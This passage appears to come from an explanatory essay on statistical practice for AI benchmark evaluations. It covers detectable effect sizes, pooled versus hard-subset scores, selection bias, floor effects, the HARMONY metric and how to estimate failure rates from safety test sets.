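*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the minimum detectable effect as the smallest difference an experiment can reliably distinguish from noise. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories change when another model reads them, approximates it as 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. A true difference of that size has an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level.

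If the two models answer different questions, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of one model. If they answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. This cancels some of the noise, because an easy draw of questions raises both models' scores. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the models' answers within each subset.

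| Measure | Standard error, one model | Detectable difference, different questions | Detectable difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled score | 1.8 points | 7.1 points | 5.1 points |
| Hard score | 4.9 points | 19.4 points | 16.2 points |
| Gap | 5.1 points | 20.3 points | 17.0 points |

The pooled score can detect differences about a third as large as the hard score can. If one model leads by 6 points on both easy and hard questions, only the pooled score is likely to detect the lead. If it leads by 20 points on the hard questions and ties on the easy ones, the hard score can detect that lead, but the pooled lead is only 4 points, which is probably too small to detect. With these numbers, the pooled score is more sensitive when the lead on easy questions is more than about a seventh of the lead on hard ones.

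Significance alone is a weaker standard than the 2.8 rule. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that scores 50% on 164 questions, with a standard error of 4 points. If two such models are tested on separate questions, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. But a true difference of 11 points would go undetected about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the true difference would have to be about 15 points.

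Running each question several times also helps. In an example by Miller that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* retells, sampling more answers per question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. The benefit can be large when much of the noise comes from randomness in the answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that this randomness typically contributed more than twice as much to the standard error of a paired comparison as the choice of questions did. Repeated runs can't make up for a lack of questions, however, because an evaluator who runs 50 hard questions a hundred times still learns little about other questions like them.

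### When the split itself is in doubt

A pooled score is the fairer comparison if one of the models is the filter model or a close relative. It doesn't put the filter model at a disadvantage by using that model's own failures to select the hard questions, provided the evaluator fixed the pool before seeing any answers.

The pooled score is also safer if evaluators haven't checked the hard questions for wrong answer keys, which distort a hard score much more than a pooled one. It is also safer if they haven't measured the gap on outside models, because the pooled score doesn't depend on the hard label being right.

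Selecting questions by models' results can change a study's main finding. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested six systems on 3,000 four-option questions about Bazi, a Chinese tradition of interpreting a person's time of birth. Half were theory questions about its rules, and half were case questions that asked the systems to interpret a particular chart. Li and Huang then removed 508 questions, including 477 that all six systems had answered correctly.

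The systems' scores fell by 3.9 to 5.9 points, and their ranking stayed the same. The smaller set was harder but did not separate the systems any better, since 11 of the 15 pairs differed significantly both before and after the selection.

The difference between theory and case scores changed much more. The systems averaged 12.4 points higher on theory in the original set and 24.5 points higher in the selected set. The selection rule kept roughly equal numbers of questions per category, and some case categories had been very large, so 462 of the 508 deleted questions were case questions. Nearly all of these case questions were easy for the systems. Selection therefore accounts for about half of the difference in the main results.

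Li and Huang describe their results on the selected set as "post-selection descriptions". They warn that the usual confidence intervals and significance tests may not be valid for this set, because the same answers helped choose the questions. They add that the set is harder for these six systems, but not necessarily more valid or harder for every model. They kept the original 3,000 questions as the reference, so readers can check any result against the full pool.

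### When scores are near the guessing floor

A hard subset can hide a real effect if models are mostly guessing on it. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same exam questions in English and Swedish. The questions come from an existing collection of ten datasets. Its builders marked up to 100 questions per dataset as hard because fewer than half of the models they tested had answered them correctly.

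The table gives averages for 14 configurations of open models, counting a model tested with and without reasoning as two. Losses are calculated before rounding.

| Questions | English | Swedish | Loss in Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 hard | 28.1% | 26.8% | 1.3 points |
| 8,893 others | 70.2% | 65.3% | 4.8 points |
| All 9,733 | 66.5% | 62.0% | 4.5 points |

The hard questions alone can hide the effect of switching to Swedish, because many of the models had almost no room to score lower. Random guessing would score 20.4% on these questions. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, for example, scored 17% on them in English and 18% in Swedish, both below chance, but lost 9.2 points in Swedish on the other questions.

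Molavi and colleagues say that the way the hard questions were selected necessarily compressed both the scores on them and the differences between languages, so a small difference on those questions is weak evidence. The three exceptions among the 14 configurations fit this explanation. They lost more on the hard questions than on the others, and all three had scored at least 37% on the hard questions in English, well above the floor.

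The hard subset also shows little of the progress from training. Molavi and colleagues trained a small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, on worked solutions in both languages. Its Swedish score rose from 23.7% to 54.8% on the other questions, but only from 21.3% to 21.9% on the hard ones. The pooled score, which rose from 23.5% to 52.0%, reflects the effect of training much better.

The 8,893 questions outside the hard subset also include difficult ones. For 1,300 of the 9,733 questions, at most two of the 14 configurations could answer the question in either language, and only 323 of those questions were in the hard subset. The limit of 100 questions per dataset may be one reason, since the most difficult datasets have many more hard questions than that.

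The limit also gives the hard subset a different mix of datasets, which explains why longer questions appear to be harder. The median hard question has 61 words, compared with 27 for the others, but when Molavi and colleagues reweighted the other questions to match the hard subset's mix, their median rose to 65 words. The mix does not explain why the loss in Swedish was so small on the hard questions, because the same reweighting only reduced the loss on the other questions from 3.5 to 3.2 points in the eight configurations used for this check.

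### When the claim is about typical use

A failure rate on selected difficult cases can be hundreds of times higher than the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which documents the model's safety tests, reports both kinds of rate. Its Production Benchmarks use difficult conversations based on real user data, and OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. On the harassment cases, 82.2% of GPT-5.5's responses were acceptable and 17.8% broke the policy.

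For the other figure, OpenAI took conversations that broadly represent ordinary traffic, had GPT-5.5 write the final reply and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would be marked as possible violations of the harassment policy. The rate on the difficult cases is more than 300 times higher. The two methods differ, and OpenAI calls the second one experimental and sometimes significantly biased. But even if the true rate in ordinary traffic were ten times the estimate, the rate on the difficult cases would still be about thirty times higher.

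OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the earlier card's warning that the error rates on the difficult cases "are not representative of average production traffic". It adds that the results of its safety tests for users under 18 do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in typical use.

The two cards also contain examples of the other problems with selected questions. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hateful content, down from 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, one set of prompts came from automated attackers told to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. OpenAI says that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Astra's lead may reflect both real improvement and the way these prompts were written.

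Even a pooled score estimates how often a model fails in practice only if the pool is a fair sample of what users ask. Pooled accuracy on medical exam questions, for instance, does not estimate how often a model gives patients bad advice.

### What a pooled score can hide

The strongest reason not to rely on a pooled score is saturation. In its GPT-5 documentation, OpenAI reported that recent models handled its original standard set of requests for disallowed content almost perfectly, so the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes. OpenAI planned to stop publishing those results and use the Production Benchmarks instead.

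On SWE-Bench Pro V2, GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 31 points on the hard tasks but by only 2.5 points on the full set. A reader who sees only the pooled scores could easily dismiss the difference between the models, although it matters to anyone whose work is as difficult as the hard tasks.

An average can also hide uneven performance across subjects. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of this called HARMONY. They divide a benchmark into k groups of similar questions and compare a model's accuracy in each group, aᵢ, with its overall accuracy, μ. If wᵢ is the group's share of the questions and b sets how quickly distance from the average counts against a group, then

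pᵢ is proportional to wᵢ × e^−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²

HARMONY = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k.

The pᵢ sum to 1. HARMONY is 1 when they are all equal and lower when a few groups account for most of the total. This happens when those groups hold most of the questions or when the model's accuracy on the other groups is far from its average. Suppose a benchmark has four groups of equal size. A model that scores 70% on each has a HARMONY of 1. A model that scores 80% on three and 40% on the fourth also averages 70%, but its HARMONY is 0.79.

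Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs geography, physics and chemistry, so a model that is strong only in biology can look strong across all the sciences. When they removed very similar questions, accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high HARMONY but changed significantly on those with low HARMONY. They recommend reporting HARMONY next to accuracy.

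HARMONY can't replace the scores for each group, though. If a model scores 90% on one half of a benchmark and 50% on the other, both halves are 20 points from the average. They therefore get equal values of pᵢ, and HARMONY is 1, the maximum. Any split into equal easy and hard halves would produce this result, however large the gap.

A more basic objection is that the pooled score, though unaffected by how the pool is divided, depends on which questions were put in it. In the example with 800 easy and 200 hard questions, M does 6 points better on the easy questions and N does 18 points better on the hard ones, so M leads by 1.2 points overall. With the same two models, N would lead if hard questions made up more than a quarter of the pool.

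*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* makes this argument in general form. It places each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measures how far, on average, the questions would have to move to match a target mix. If the difference between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the benchmark misstates their difference under the target mix by at most

L × average distance.

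Suppose one model's lead over another changes by at most 50 points from the easiest questions to the hardest, and the average distance is 0.10. The lead measured on the benchmark can then be off by up to 5 points, so a lead of 3 points might reverse under the target mix, but a lead of 8 points could not.

When the target was an even spread of difficulty, 10 of the 25 benchmarks in the study had a distance of at least 0.10 from it. An even spread is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the intended use, and the study proves that it is the best choice in the worst case. But what counts as even depends on how the researchers scale difficulty and which questions mark the two ends. For a model that will mostly handle routine requests, a pool of mainly easy questions may be closer to the right target than an even one.

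This objection applies at least as much to a hard-only score, which gives the easy questions no weight. Evaluators can answer it by publishing accuracy at each level of difficulty along with the pooled score, so readers can weight the levels to suit their own use.

### What to report for each purpose

The safer way to rank models is by their pooled score on a set of questions fixed before any model answered them, with intervals based on question-by-question comparisons. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two languages spoken in Namibia, takes a similar approach, with a main score that covers all 180 items of a hidden test set. Scores for individual grammatical features, with about nine items each, will help explain where a system does poorly but won't be used for headline rankings. A score on the hard questions is a reasonable basis for ranking if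 the pool is saturated, outside models confirm the split, and the comparison excludes the model used to define the split and any related models.

An evaluator using the split for diagnosis should report the easy score, the hard score and the gap, each with an interval and the number of questions. Breaking the results down by subject and question format also helps, as does reading a sample of the failures. A small hard subset is less of a problem here, because finding types of error doesn't require a precise average.

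Tracking progress requires keeping the questions, prompts and scoring rules the same over time, and reporting both the pooled score and the score at each difficulty level. The Swedish results show why both are useful, since a score on hard questions can miss a large improvement when it is near the floor, as a pooled score can when it is near the ceiling. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* proves that a benchmark with no questions in some range of difficulty can miss progress confined to that range, however often evaluators repeat the test. When evaluators add harder questions, they should run older models on them too.

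To estimate a failure rate, evaluators need a random and usually large sample of the situations the claim is about. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes between comparing two models and setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. A two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, that chance is only 22.6%. But if a model handles all 520 safely, its failure rate on similar requests is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

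Evaluators who oversample difficult cases to find rare failures can still estimate the overall failure rate if they know how common those cases are in normal use. Suppose difficult requests make up 1% of traffic, and a model fails 10% of them and 0.01% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.11%. Reporting only the failure rate on difficult requests would overstate the overall rate about ninetyfold.
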